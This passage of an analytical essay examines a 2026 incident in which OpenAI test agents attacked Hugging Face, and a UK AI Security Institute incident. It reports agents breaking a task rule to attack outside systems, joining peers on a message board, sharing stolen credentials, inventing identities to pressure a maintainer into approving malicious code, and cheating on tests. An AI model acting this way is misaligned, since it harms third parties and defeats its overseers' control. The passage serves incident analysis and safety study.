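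Indifference is also part of the explanation. Hawking's dam builder wants nothing from the ants, while the agents wanted Hugging Face's data, but the trouble they caused the company was a side effect that they neither wanted nor benefited from. They weren't completely indifferent, since a few refused or held back, but most gave the company's interests less weight than a passing score.

None of the four routes covers loyalty, or the tendency to go along with the group. Loyalty is one of the kinder human motives, but here it made the attack larger. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

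### Supervision or motive

Many accounts of the incident barely rely on the idea of motive. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its products normally have, and had unintentionally given agents impossible tasks. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

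A similar incident later that month fits this reading. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a test. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents invented online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The attempts failed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not explicitly told them what not to do there.

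An open route to the internet explains how OpenAI's agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they went there. Most programs with an internet connection never attack anyone. An inquiry into a lion's escape from a zoo can focus on who left the gate open because zoos already know what lions want. The task told the agents to use only one particular flaw, but they went to great lengths to get around that rule. METR (2025) had already found models cheating on tests while aware that their users didn't want it. The Decoder reports that METR now wants companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training produced them.

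The two readings suggest different fixes. Better supervision would stop agents from reaching their targets, while changes to training might make them less inclined to try. OpenAI says it is doing both. In preliminary tests after the incident, it found that the software and instructions from one of its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. That supports the supervision reading, but the instructions may also have changed what the models had reason to do, as the coffee robot's penalty did. With the same reduction in July, about seven of the 700 attackers would have remained, and one agent was enough to find the credentials and share them with the rest.
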